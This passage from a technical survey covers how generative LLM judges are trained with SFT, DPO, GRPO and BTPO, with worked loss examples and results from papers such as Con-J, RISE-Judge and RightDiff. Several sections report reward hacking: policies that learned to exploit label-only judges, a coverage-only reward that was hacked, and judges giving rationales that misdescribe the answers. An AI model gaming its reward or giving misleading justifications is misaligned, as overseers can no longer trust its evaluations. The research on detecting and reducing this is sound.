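They also trained the same model to solve problems. The full loss was L_verify + λ·L_solve, where L_verify is the SFT loss on the verdicts, L_solve is the SFT loss on the text of correct solutions, and λ sets the balance between them. A scalar reward model without its original output layer cannot write solutions, so a developer would have to keep that layer alongside the scalar one to train the model on both tasks. For the generative judge, both tasks are next-token prediction, so adding the second task only changes the mix of training data.

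Adding correct solutions to the training data improved verification on every task tested, although adding too many made it worse. A plausible explanation is that worked solutions contain the steps a right answer needs, which verdicts leave out. With the joint loss, the label-only judge performed about as well as a conventional scorer, or slightly better.

### Pre-training and label smoothing in GRAM

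In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) extended label distillation to pairs of responses and added a stage that needs no labels. They started from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and used 400,000 response pairs from a public preference dataset.

In the pre-training stage, they hid the preference labels and trained the model to write both responses to each prompt, one after the other. The loss is −log π(y_a, y_b | x), where x is the prompt. It splits into two terms:

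−log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

The second term trains the model to predict one response given the other, which the researchers argue builds general knowledge of how responses relate. Because order doesn't matter at this stage, the researchers could swap the responses to create more examples. In fine-tuning, the model received an instruction, the prompt and both responses, and learned to output "A" or "B".

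Skipping the pre-training stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, and leaving out only the second term lowered it by 1.9. This supports the researchers' argument, but a model with pre-training and no preference labels performed comparably once they forced it to output a verdict. Pre-training on good and bad responses alike gives no direct signal about quality, so much of the ability to judge responses was probably already present in the Llama models, which had been through instruction training.

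Fine-tuning also used label smoothing, which moves a small share ε of the target probability from the correct verdict to the other one. For a pair labelled A, the loss is:

−(1 − ε) log P(A) − ε log P(B)

Write g for the gap z_A − z_B. Then P(A) = σ(g) and P(B) = σ(−g), and since log σ(−g) = log σ(g) − g, the loss simplifies to:

−log σ(g) + εg

The first term has the form of the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises wide gaps between the logits. With ε = 0.1, the value the researchers chose, smoothing acts as a soft label that treats every annotation as 90% reliable, so the loss is lowest when P(A) = 0.9, a gap of 2.2. At a gap of 3, the plain loss would still push the logits further apart, with a weight of 0.05. Smoothing subtracts 0.1 from that weight, so training narrows the gap instead.

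Wang, Gan and colleagues present this result as a link between generative and scalar models, but the link is only in the form of the loss. Both logits still depend on the full input, so GRAM can produce cyclic preferences and position bias, and its developers average over both response orders when they use it. A developer could also add the same penalty to a scalar reward model, so a benefit from smoothing would not be evidence for generative output. GRAM generalised better than scalar models trained on the same preference data, but it combined generative output with pairwise input, pre-training and smoothing, so the comparison does not show how much the output form contributed.

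### The missing reasons

A hard label that chooses between two verdicts carries at most one bit of information, and a digit from 0 to 9 carries at most about 3.3 bits. The label on the train question marks A as better without indicating whether A won because its arithmetic was right, because it was shorter or because it lacked a friendly sign-off. A judge could fit this label by learning any of these rules, and only pairs on which the rules disagree can distinguish between them. If correct answers in the training data also tend to be short, the judge may learn to favor short answers.

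A label also doesn't show where an error is. A solution like the one about streaming services, which overlooked the word "each", is labeled only "No" in training. Zhang and colleagues report that their label-only judges and the conventional scorer missed subtle mistakes of this kind that reasoning judges caught. A label-only judge also writes no intermediate steps, so it must do any checking within the computation for a single token.

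Leaving out the reasons can appear to make little difference on fixed tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, label-only judges after training agreed with gpt-oss-120b nearly as well as reasoning judges did, but policies trained against the label-only judges learned to exploit them. The reasoning judges had first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's analyses along with its grades. The researchers found this step essential, and reinforcement learning on the grades alone did not replace it.

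## Judges trained on written judgments with SFT and DPO

A written judgment gives the reasons for a verdict, which a label leaves out. Written judgments from people are expensive, so most human preference datasets contain only labels. Developers therefore have a language model write the judgments, and they check its verdicts against the labels. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes SFT as the most widely used way to train judges. SFT teaches a judge to reproduce the judgments with correct verdicts, and DPO also uses those with incorrect verdicts.

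### Con-J step by step

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (October 2024), Ye, Li and colleagues introduced Con-J, a judge they trained from Alibaba's chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Human annotators provided the labels by comparing answers in creative writing (about 120,000 pairs), mathematics (50,000) and code (50,000).

For each pair of answers, the model samples eight judgments, each with a rationale followed by a verdict. A program marks a judgment as positive if its verdict matches the annotator's label, and as negative if the verdict is wrong or unclear. The researchers match each positive judgment with a different negative one, which yields at most four pairs of judgments, when the eight split evenly.

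For the train question, one judgment might calculate that the traveller arrives at 16:15 and select answer A. Another might select answer B because it shows its working. The label is A, so the first judgment becomes the preferred text and the second the rejected text.

Papers on these judges use "preference pair" for both a pair of answers and a pair of judgments. For the answers, A and B, a person decided which was better. The two judgments both compare A and B, and the program ranked them by their verdicts alone, without an annotator reading them.

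Sampling often produces no pair of judgments, because all eight verdicts agree. If the model is right 90% of the time on a question, all eight verdicts will be right in 43% of cases. Ye and colleagues therefore added one more pair for every question by giving the model hints. They told it that A was better and asked for the reasons, then told it that B was better and asked again. In training, both judgments come after the original instruction, without the hint.

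### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed DPO, which trains a policy on preferences between responses without reinforcement learning. When developers train a judge this way, the two responses being compared are judgments, and the input p contains the instruction, the question and the two answers being judged.

Suppose that a reward r(p, j) measured the quality of a judgment j. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) begins with the model that best balances a high reward against a low KL divergence from a reference model π₀:

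π(j | p) = π₀(j | p) · e^(r(p, j)/β) / Z(p)

Here β sets the weight of the divergence, and Z(p) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(p, j) = β log [π(j | p) / π₀(j | p)] + β log Z(p)

The last term depends only on the input, so it cancels when one judgment's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred judgment j⁺ and a rejected judgment j⁻:

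L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(j⁺ | p) / π₀(j⁺ | p)] − β log [π(j⁻ | p) / π₀(j⁻ | p)])

DPO does not use a separate reward model. The reference π₀ is a frozen copy of the judge from before DPO, so each log-ratio measures how much DPO has raised or lowered the probability of one judgment.

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the preferred judgment's log-ratio to 2, about 7.4 times its original probability, and lowers the rejected one's to −1, about 0.37 times. With β = 0.1, σ(0.1 × 3) = σ(0.3) = 0.57, and the loss falls to 0.55. Reaching 0.9 would take a gap of 22 between the log-ratios. A gap that large can come from small changes per token, because a log-ratio adds up the changes over every token and a judgment can have hundreds.

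Only the gap affects the loss. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 give the same 0.55 as +2 and −1, although the preferred judgment is now about 150 times less likely than it was at the start. The lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, which may be worse than either. Developers guard against this by adding the SFT loss on the preferred judgment, with a small weight α:

L = L_DPO − α log π(j⁺ | p)

With α = 0.2, the total loss is 1.4 higher at −5 and −8 than at +2 and −1. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a judge that the company Atla trained with the same combination. In Atla's own comparison, *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*, the added term produced a wider gap between good and bad judgments than DPO alone.

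Con-J provides little evidence about whether this term helps, because Ye and colleagues set its weight α to one millionth. In the example with β = 0.1, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the preferred judgment with a weight of 0.043, more than 40,000 times the SFT term's weight.

### Learning the style without the decision

Ye and colleagues also trained one version with SFT alone, on the positive judgments, and another with DPO but without hints. The table gives the percentage of preferences each version predicted correctly.

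| Version | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Full Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

SFT alone added 0.8 to 1.8 points, while the full method added 8.4 to 21.6 points and matched or beat a scalar reward model trained on the same preferences.

The researchers' explanation is that correct judgments of different questions can look almost identical. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" may be right for one pair of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped may be right for another. The SFT loss is a sum over all tokens, and nearly all of them belong to the shared wording. If everything except the choice of answer followed a template, a model that had memorised the template but chose at random would have a loss of only 0.69 per judgment,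 so learning to choose correctly could reduce the loss by no more than that. With DPO, the template appears in both the preferred and the rejected judgment, so making it more likely raises both log-ratios and barely changes the gap between them.

But the SFT version of Con-J was at a disadvantage because it was trained on judgments that the same model had written and could easily write again. A judge can learn more from a stronger model's judgments, and in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, SFT on a larger model's analyses was an essential step. SFT may still help less with harder judgments. *JudgeLRM* (2025) compared five categories of question and found that judges gained less from SFT in categories where more questions required reasoning, although five categories are few to draw a trend from.

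Without the hints, performance fell by 11.1 points in creative writing and 7.6 in mathematics. The 1.9-point drop in code was not statistically significant. Some of the drop may come from having fewer pairs, with none for questions where the model's verdicts always agreed. Such questions could also be used with a training method that needs no pairs, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which is one of the methods *JURIST* (2026) applies to judges of computer code.

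### Who writes the judgments

When the judge writes its own training judgments, as in Con-J, the rejected texts contain mistakes it actually makes, and the developer doesn't need a stronger model. But DPO can only select among reasons the model already produces. A hint guarantees a judgment for each side, but the model then writes reasons for a conclusion it has been given. If the model is told that answer A to the train question is better, it might praise A for being concise without checking the arithmetic, and that judgment would still count as positive.

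Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained RISE-Judge first on judgments written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and then on its own. GPT-4o assessed each preference pair twice, with the answers in both orders. Where it chose the labelled winner both times, the researchers used its judgment for SFT, which taught a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters to analyse answers step by step. They kept the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong or judged inconsistently for DPO. The SFT model wrote six judgments of each of these pairs, and the researchers matched correct judgments with incorrect ones to form the DPO examples. Each stage used about 20,000 examples, and doubling the DPO set made no clear difference.

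RISE-Judge scored 87.7 on RewardBench after SFT and 92.7 after DPO. Alibaba's instruction-trained Qwen2.5 scored 87.0 without judge training and 91.8 with DPO alone. DPO added about five points in both cases. SFT may have added much more than the 0.7-point difference between 87.0 and 87.7, because it began with a base model that had no instruction training.

Using only the cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the label for DPO concentrates training on hard comparisons, and probably also on wrong labels, since a capable judge will often disagree with those. Skywork's experiment with reversed labels suggested that public preference data contain many wrong labels. When the label is wrong, DPO trains the judge to defend the worse answer. The five-point gain suggests that most of the labels were correct, at least for questions like those in RewardBench.

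Yu and colleagues used DPO to train RISE-Judge on pairs of judgments, then used it again to train a policy on pairs of responses. They chose each pair of responses by having RISE-Judge compare 16 responses to a prompt in a knockout tournament and taking the best and worst. On AlignBench, a Chinese test that GPT-4o graded out of ten, the policy's score rose from 7.20 to 7.60, compared with 7.40 when GPT-4o chose the pairs.

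*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described DPO for judges in September 2024, a few weeks before Con-J. The 2025 conference version reports on three judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 680,000 pairs. The teacher model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote 20 judgments per input, which the researchers sorted by verdict. The largest judge started from the same Llama model as its teacher.

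In 70% of the pairs, the two texts were full judgments. Another 15% contained only the verdicts, without the written analysis, because a few tokens settle the verdict of a long judgment, while DPO spreads its effect over all of them. In the earlier example, the preferred judgment could reach +2 if each of 200 tokens became 1% more likely, with no meaningful change in the verdict. With a bare verdict, the whole change has to come from the verdict's own tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that these short pairs were critical to accuracy, even when the trained judge wrote an analysis. *Atla Selene Mini* used a similar method, with 30% bare verdicts.

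The remaining 15% reversed the task, so the model read a judgment and had to reconstruct the response or responses it described. The preferred text was the original, whatever its quality, and the rejected text was a smaller model's attempt. The researchers reported that this also improved the judges.

The 70-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench, the same as RISE-Judge, which has less than half as many parameters and was trained on about one-seventeenth as many examples. But the larger dataset also trained the judges to give ratings and to check whether single responses met a requirement.

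*FairJudge* (2026) takes preferred judgments from a stronger teacher and rejected ones from the current judge or a weaker one. Because the two judgments in each pair come from different models, the judge could lower its loss by adopting the teacher's phrasing without making better decisions. Con-J avoids this because one model writes both judgments.

Some developers also train judges without human labels. *Self-Judge* (2024) prompts an instruction-trained model for quality scores and trains a judge to predict them, so the judge is trained to reproduce any systematic error in the scores. Other researchers get labels without an annotator by treating an off-topic response as the worse of two. Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge that learned from its own judgments, scored 90.0 on RewardBench in the comparison by Wang, Xu and colleagues, which suggests that a judge can score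 highly there without a stronger teacher.

### Solving a problem and judging answers to it

A model may misjudge answers to problems that it can solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, had several models solve problems and also choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each one. The models chose the incorrect answer for 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

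In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly worked out that the coordinates of a point on a graph added up to 10, but when it judged two answers to the same question, it described 4 as accurate and criticised 10. The models' judging accuracy rose to around 95% when the prompt included the correct solution. They could therefore compare answers well enough, but often did not solve the problem properly while judging.

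SFT and DPO on judgments did little to close this gap. The 7-billion-parameter RISE-Judge misjudged 34.9% of the problems it could solve, compared with 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures are only roughly comparable, because each covers a different set of solved problems and RISE-Judge was trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

Sun, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning instead. Their judge had to write its own solution before assessing the answers, and earned 0.5 points for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict. For questions with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, a scalar reward model assessed the solution. The share of misjudged problems fell to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict gave 30.4%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. Solving the problem therefore helped the judge only when training also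 rewarded correct verdicts.

Developers can also use a prompt, instead of training, to make a judge write its own answer before it critically reads the others. The Arena-Hard judge prompt, which *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces, includes this instruction.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Sorting judgments by their verdicts does not check the reasons given for them. With two answers to choose from, a judgment based on irrelevant reasons still has about a 50% chance of reaching the right verdict. If it does, DPO makes the entire text more likely, including its mistakes.

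Ye and colleagues looked for this problem in five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgments. GPT-4o rated whether each rationale was correct and whether it supported the verdict. As training continued, the verdicts and rationales became more accurate, but the rationales supported the verdicts less often. The researchers suspect the verdicts improved faster because the labels supervise only the verdicts.

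In one example, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. The question asks how much they must build on each of the two remaining days. The first answer gives 700 metres, and the second gives 475, which is correct. Con-J chose the second answer, but its rationale described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and did not mention the first answer's calculation error, which would mislead someone who read the rationale to check the verdict.

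GPT-4o's ratings could be wrong, and the researchers left out every question on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, which may have removed the hardest cases. The published version of the paper, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), added human ratings and again found that training made the rationales more accurate. In the earlier version, the untrained model also judged better when it could read a trained Con-J's rationales. That is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a rationale often reveals which answer Con-J chose, and the untrained model may have followed that choice.

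Training on rationales can still protect a judge from misleading patterns in the data. Ye and colleagues tested this with pairs of correct and wrong answers to mathematics questions. In some of the training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in everyday language and the wrong one in formal language. The test pairs reversed the styles. Con-J trained without rationales did significantly worse than the full version once more than 20% of the training pairs contained the false clue. When the clue was instead a redundant restatement at the end of the correct answer, the threshold was 33%. The two versions did about equally well on unaltered questions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

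### Training data fixed in advance

The judge also changes during DPO, while its training pairs stay the same. Con-J sampled all its judgments from the untrained model. As the judge improves, some rejected judgments contain mistakes it no longer makes, and no pair covers its new mistakes. RISE-Judge reduced this mismatch by sampling judgments after SFT, but the pairs matched the model only at the start of DPO. A developer could pause training at intervals, sample new judgments and build new pairs. In reinforcement learning, the judge continually learns from judgments it has just written, and some versions reward the reasons as well as the verdict.

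## Judges trained by reinforcement learning

A written judgment is hard to grade, but a program can easily check its verdict against a label, so reinforcement learning relies on that check. For each pair of answers, the judge writes several judgments, and training makes those with correct verdicts more likely and the others less likely. Developers train models the same way on mathematics problems with known answers.

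### The GRPO objective

Most of these judges use GRPO. In the version used by *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the judge samples G judgments y_1 to y_G for one input, and training maximises:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min[ρ_it · A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A_i] − β · KL }

A_i is the advantage of judgment i. GRPO computes it from the rewards r in the group:

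A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the judge writes four judgments of the train question and picks answers A, A, B and A. The label is A, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The three correct judgments each get an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43 = +0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.43 = −1.73. If only one of eight judgments were correct, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, so a rare success has a large effect. Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, even correct arithmetic in a judgment that reached the wrong verdict.

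The ratio ρ_it is the probability of token t under the current judge divided by its probability under the version that sampled the judgment. It starts at 1 and changes as training updates the judge several times on the same batch. The study set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.3, so a token stops affecting the update once it has become 30% more likely in a successful judgment or 20% less likely in a failed one. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that clipping doesn't block corrections. If a token in a successful judgment has become less likely, with a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so training can still raise the token's probability.

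Dividing by the length |y_i| gives every judgment the same total weight, so a token in a 1,000-token analysis counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token analysis. The last term penalises KL divergence from the starting model, but the researchers set its weight β to zero because the penalty didn't improve their judges. Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek, used a larger penalty instead, which kept the output format intact without a separate reward for it.

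### Rewards for verdicts and grades

For pairwise judges, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label, 0 if it did not, and −1 if the output contained no valid verdict. For judges that grade one response from 0 to 9, the reward for a predicted grade ŝ and a correct grade s was:

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

The largest possible squared error is 81, and invalid output again received a reward of −1. If the correct grade is 7, a judge receives a reward of 0.99 for predicting 8 and 0.56 for predicting 1. The reward therefore takes into account the order of the grades, which the cross-entropy loss does not.

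GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even small differences can matter. If four judgments give grades of 7, 7, 8 and 5, their advantages are +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68. But if the last judgment is malformed, the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73, and the difference between a 7 and an 8 almost disappears. After SFT, the judges produced malformed output 5% to 10% of the time. At that rate, between 34% and 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one malformed judgment. This may help explain why the researchers found that reinforcement learning mainly improved formatting, reducing the rate of malformed output to below 1%.

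Reinforcement learning could not replace supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on analyses written by gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge. Skipping SFT lowered agreement with the gold judge (where 100 is perfect) from 85.9 to 85.1 for the 4-billion-parameter judge and from 89.3 to 86.0 for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Policies trained against the judges trained without SFT learned to exploit them.

### Principles, rubrics and order consistency

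Liu and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles before it assesses the responses. For the train question, it might write that the arrival time must be correct and that tone matters less, then critique each answer and score it from 1 to 10. In a preliminary test on a difficult part of RewardBench, writing its own principles raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-27B from 59.1% to 64.0%. Accuracy reached 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, but the researchers had used the right answers to select principles that led to correct scores, so some of the further gain may come from that selection.

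Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sampled judgments. The researchers discarded judgments with wrong scores and inputs on which every sample was right. They sampled some judgments with the correct answer in the prompt, but these sometimes skipped the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. In the reinforcement learning stage, a judgment received a reward of +1 if it scored the best response above all the others and −1 otherwise. Because GRPO normalizes rewards, using 1 and 0 instead would give the same advantages.

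Reinforcement learning raised the average score over four test sets from 68.8 to 69.9. Without the sampled judgments in the supervised fine-tuning stage, it raised the score from 66.1 to 68.7, recovering most of the points lost by omitting them. A version that wrote no principles scored 67.5.

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses many times and add up the scores. With 32 judgments, the average rose to 71.0. The researchers then trained a scalar model to predict which judgments were correct. Counting only the half it rated highest raised the average to 72.8.

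*RM-R1* (2025) describes a judge that writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the given question, before comparing the answers. Its developers used distillation from high-quality synthetic judgments to teach an instruction-trained model to reason, then applied reinforcement learning on preference data. They report that the resulting judges beat larger models by up to 4.9% on average.

Whitehouse and colleagues designed J1's rewards to reduce both errors and biases such as position bias. Training can encourage consistency by showing the judge each pair in both orders and giving a reward only if both verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the first answer would then receive no reward, whereas it would receive half the available reward if each verdict were rewarded separately. They found that J1 judged better as it learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck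 the responses.

The judge in *JudgeLRM* reads both answers together, reasons step by step and then scores each from 1 to 10. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid bias from order, length and style, but this instruction has no direct effect on the reward.

A judge can also learn to use tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced TIR-Judge, which writes code, runs it and continues reasoning from the result. On the train question, it could calculate the arrival time with code instead of working it out in text. The developers report gains of up to 6.4% over other reasoning judges when scoring single responses and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. One version used only reinforcement learning, and another started with a small amount of distillation.

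### Reasoning as an unobserved variable

A correct verdict earns the judge the same reward whether it strongly or only slightly preferred the better answer. Feng, He and colleagues argue in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2026) that rewarding both equally discards what makes the Bradley–Terry model reliable. Their method, BTPO, trains a reasoning judge to maximise the probability of the annotators' choices, as a scalar reward model does.

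The judge reads one response y at a time, writes an analysis o, and then gets the question "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" is the score. This probability depends on the analysis, and a different sample could give a different score. Preference data contain only the annotators' choices, so Feng and colleagues treat the analysis as an unobserved variable and average over everything the judge might write:

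u(y) = average over o of π(Yes | y, o)

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = u(y⁺) / [u(y⁺) + u(y⁻)]

This is Bradley and Terry's original formula, with the average probability of "Yes" as the strength. The loss is −log P, and its gradient is:

−(1 − P) · [∇ log u(y⁺) − ∇ log u(y⁻)]

Each log u is the logarithm of an average over all possible analyses, so the judge has to estimate it from samples. A common shortcut is to replace the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which can never be larger. That doesn't work here because u appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the shortcut's error would push the result in opposite directions. BTPO instead samples n analyses and estimates the gradient as:

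∇ log u(y) ≈ Σ_i w_i [∇ log π(Yes | y, o_i) + ∇ log π(o_i | y)]

The weight w_i is the probability of "Yes" after analysis i, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all n analyses. The two terms in the brackets train the judge to score responses and to write analyses.

Suppose four analyses of the correct answer to the train question give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, while four analyses of the wrong answer give 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 0.7 and 0.35, so P is 0.67 and the pair has a weight of 0.33. For the wrong answer, the analysis that led to 0.8 has a weight of 0.57 and the others have 0.14 each. Training therefore mainly discourages the analysis that supported the wrong answer.

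BTPO differs from rewarding correct verdicts mainly in the factor 1 − P, which concentrates training on pairs that the judge gets wrong, as the loss for scalar reward models does. GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 weights pairs differently because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the judge is right with probability P, the GRPO update raises the log-odds of a correct verdict with a weight of √(P(1 − P)), ignoring clipping. This weight is 0.3 when P is either 0.9 or 0.1, while the BTPO weights are 0.1 and 0.9, respectively.

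Feng and colleagues compared methods on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each judge predicted correctly. All three judges started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| Pairwise judge trained with GRPO | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
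| BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |

The objective may not account for all of these large gaps. Feng and colleagues trained their own GRPO judges without an SFT stage, and formatting errors counted against those judges. BTPO avoids such errors because it uses the probability of "Yes" directly instead of searching the text for a verdict. RM-R1 had an SFT stage, yet it scored close to chance on the mathematics pairs, which is odd for a judge that does well on reasoning questions in RewardBench.

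Removing the factor 1 − P and leaving everything else unchanged gives better evidence for the objective. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. An ordinary scalar reward model scored 69.2% and 77.2%, respectively. BTPO therefore beat the scalar model by 1.3 percentage points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by 4.4 points on mathematics, where a written analysis is more useful.

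### Right verdicts by luck

A correct answer to a mathematics problem is good evidence of correct reasoning, because a wrong solution rarely produces the right number. A correct verdict on two answers is much weaker evidence, because a judge can choose the better answer for the wrong reasons. When the verdict is correct, GRPO, like DPO, reinforces the whole judgment, including any mistakes in its reasons.

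Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reach correct verdicts for flawed reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators also explain their choices, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the judges' reasons with the annotators'. Among correct verdicts, the reasons were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. In one example, a judge chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its clearer structure. The judge described both answers as factually correct, but the annotator had rejected the other one for its historical errors.

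These rates may be somewhat too high, because a judge can have a valid reason that the annotator didn't mention. The researchers checked their measure on only 49 hand-labelled critiques. Gemini was right 92% of the time when it compared a critique's main arguments with those in the human critique, but only 73% of the time when it assessed the critique without seeing the human one. Asking another language model whether a judge's reasons are sound is therefore a poor substitute for human explanations.

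### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues added a bonus for matching the annotator's reasons. A wrong verdict earns 0 and malformed output −1, while a correct verdict earns:

r = 1 + λ · R_process

The process reward, R_process, is 1 if the judge's main arguments are similar enough to the annotator's, and 0 otherwise. The similarity measure, F1, combines the share of the judge's arguments that match the annotator's with the share of the annotator's arguments that the judge covers. Rewarding coverage alone led to reward hacking.

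In the train example, suppose λ is 0.5 and only the first of the three correct judgments mentions the arithmetic error. The rewards become 1.5, 1, 0 and 1, and the advantages are +1.15, +0.23, −1.61 and +0.23. The two correct judgments with poor reasons are still reinforced, but much less than the one with good reasons. The bonus also lets the judge learn when all its verdicts are correct.

Few datasets contain written explanations, so the researchers trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus computed from HelpSteer3's explanations, and used its predictions as the bonus for other data. They kept updating MetaRM while training the judge, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only to examples with human explanations worked worse than giving no bonus.

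For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the judge's scores with the bonus on the seven test sets average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The critiques also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the critiques, 87.2% of the revised programs passed a coding test, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the judge trained on verdicts alone. The bonus increased training time by 26%.

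Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, apply a stricter rule. Their judge lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into a rubric, assesses both answers on each criterion and gives its verdict. The reward is a product:

r = R_out · R_align

R_out is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_align measures how much of a reference list of reasons the judge found, so a correct verdict with none of these reasons gets no reward. If the list has K items, only the judge's first K claims count. Without this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair on average, compared with 3.3 for the full method. Claims and items are matched one to one, so a vague claim cannot match several items.

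*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes STEP-GRM, which checks a judge's decision on each criterion in a rubric. For every criterion, the judge marks one of two answers, A or B, as better or marks a tie. A separate model, called the probe, compares the answers on that criterion alone, without seeing the judge's final verdict. The reward adds the share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree to the reward for the verdict. A judge that picks A and then awards it every criterion therefore loses reward wherever the probe disagrees. This check doesn't require a reference rubric, but another part of the training uses one. The judge model processes its own judgment again with the reference rubric in the prompt, and the loss favours tokens that the rubric makes more likely.

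The table shows how the three methods reward verdicts and reasons, leaving out rewards for format and taking the extreme cases for the reasons.

| Method | Right verdict, good reasons | Right verdict, bad reasons | Wrong verdict, good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations (Wang and colleagues) | 1 + λ | 1 | 0 |
| RightDiff | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| STEP-GRM | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Judges seem to score better when good reasoning earns little or no credit after a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues' judge averaged 63.4% when it could earn the bonus only with a correct verdict, and 62.8% when it could also earn it with a wrong one. RightDiff's RM-Bench score fell from 76.1 to 74.0 when its two rewards were added instead of multiplied. STEP-GRM also gives credit for good reasoning when the verdict is wrong and was not tested without it, so a stricter reward might improve that judge too.

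Both RightDiff and STEP-GRM provide evidence that rewarding verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. Their developers started with SFT and then selected 5,000 pairs that the judge had answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts, so that nearly every group would contain both successes and failures. They tested the judges' reasons on HelpSteer3:

| Judge and stage | Correct verdicts (%) | Measure of reasons | Score |
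|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff, after SFT | 74.5 | Human reasons found (%) | 68.3 |
| RightDiff, verdict reward only | 75.1 | Human reasons found (%) | 54.1 |
| RightDiff, full reward | 77.7 | Human reasons found (%) | 79.6 |
| STEP-GRM, after SFT | 72.8 | Correct decisions on matched criteria (%) | 58.6 |
| STEP-GRM, verdict reward only | 74.9 | Correct decisions on matched criteria (%) | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM, full reward | 76.7 | Correct decisions on matched criteria (%) | 65.8 |

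In both cases, the verdict reward slightly improved the verdicts while the reasons got worse, and rewarding the reasons improved both. The two papers share a lead author, sources of training data and base models, so their results are not independent. Language models also converted the annotators' explanations into the reference reasons and helped to score the results. STEP-GRM's score on a separate measure of whether its criteria matched the annotators' rose only from 30.2 after SFT to 35.3 with the full reward.

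## Accuracy on fixed test sets

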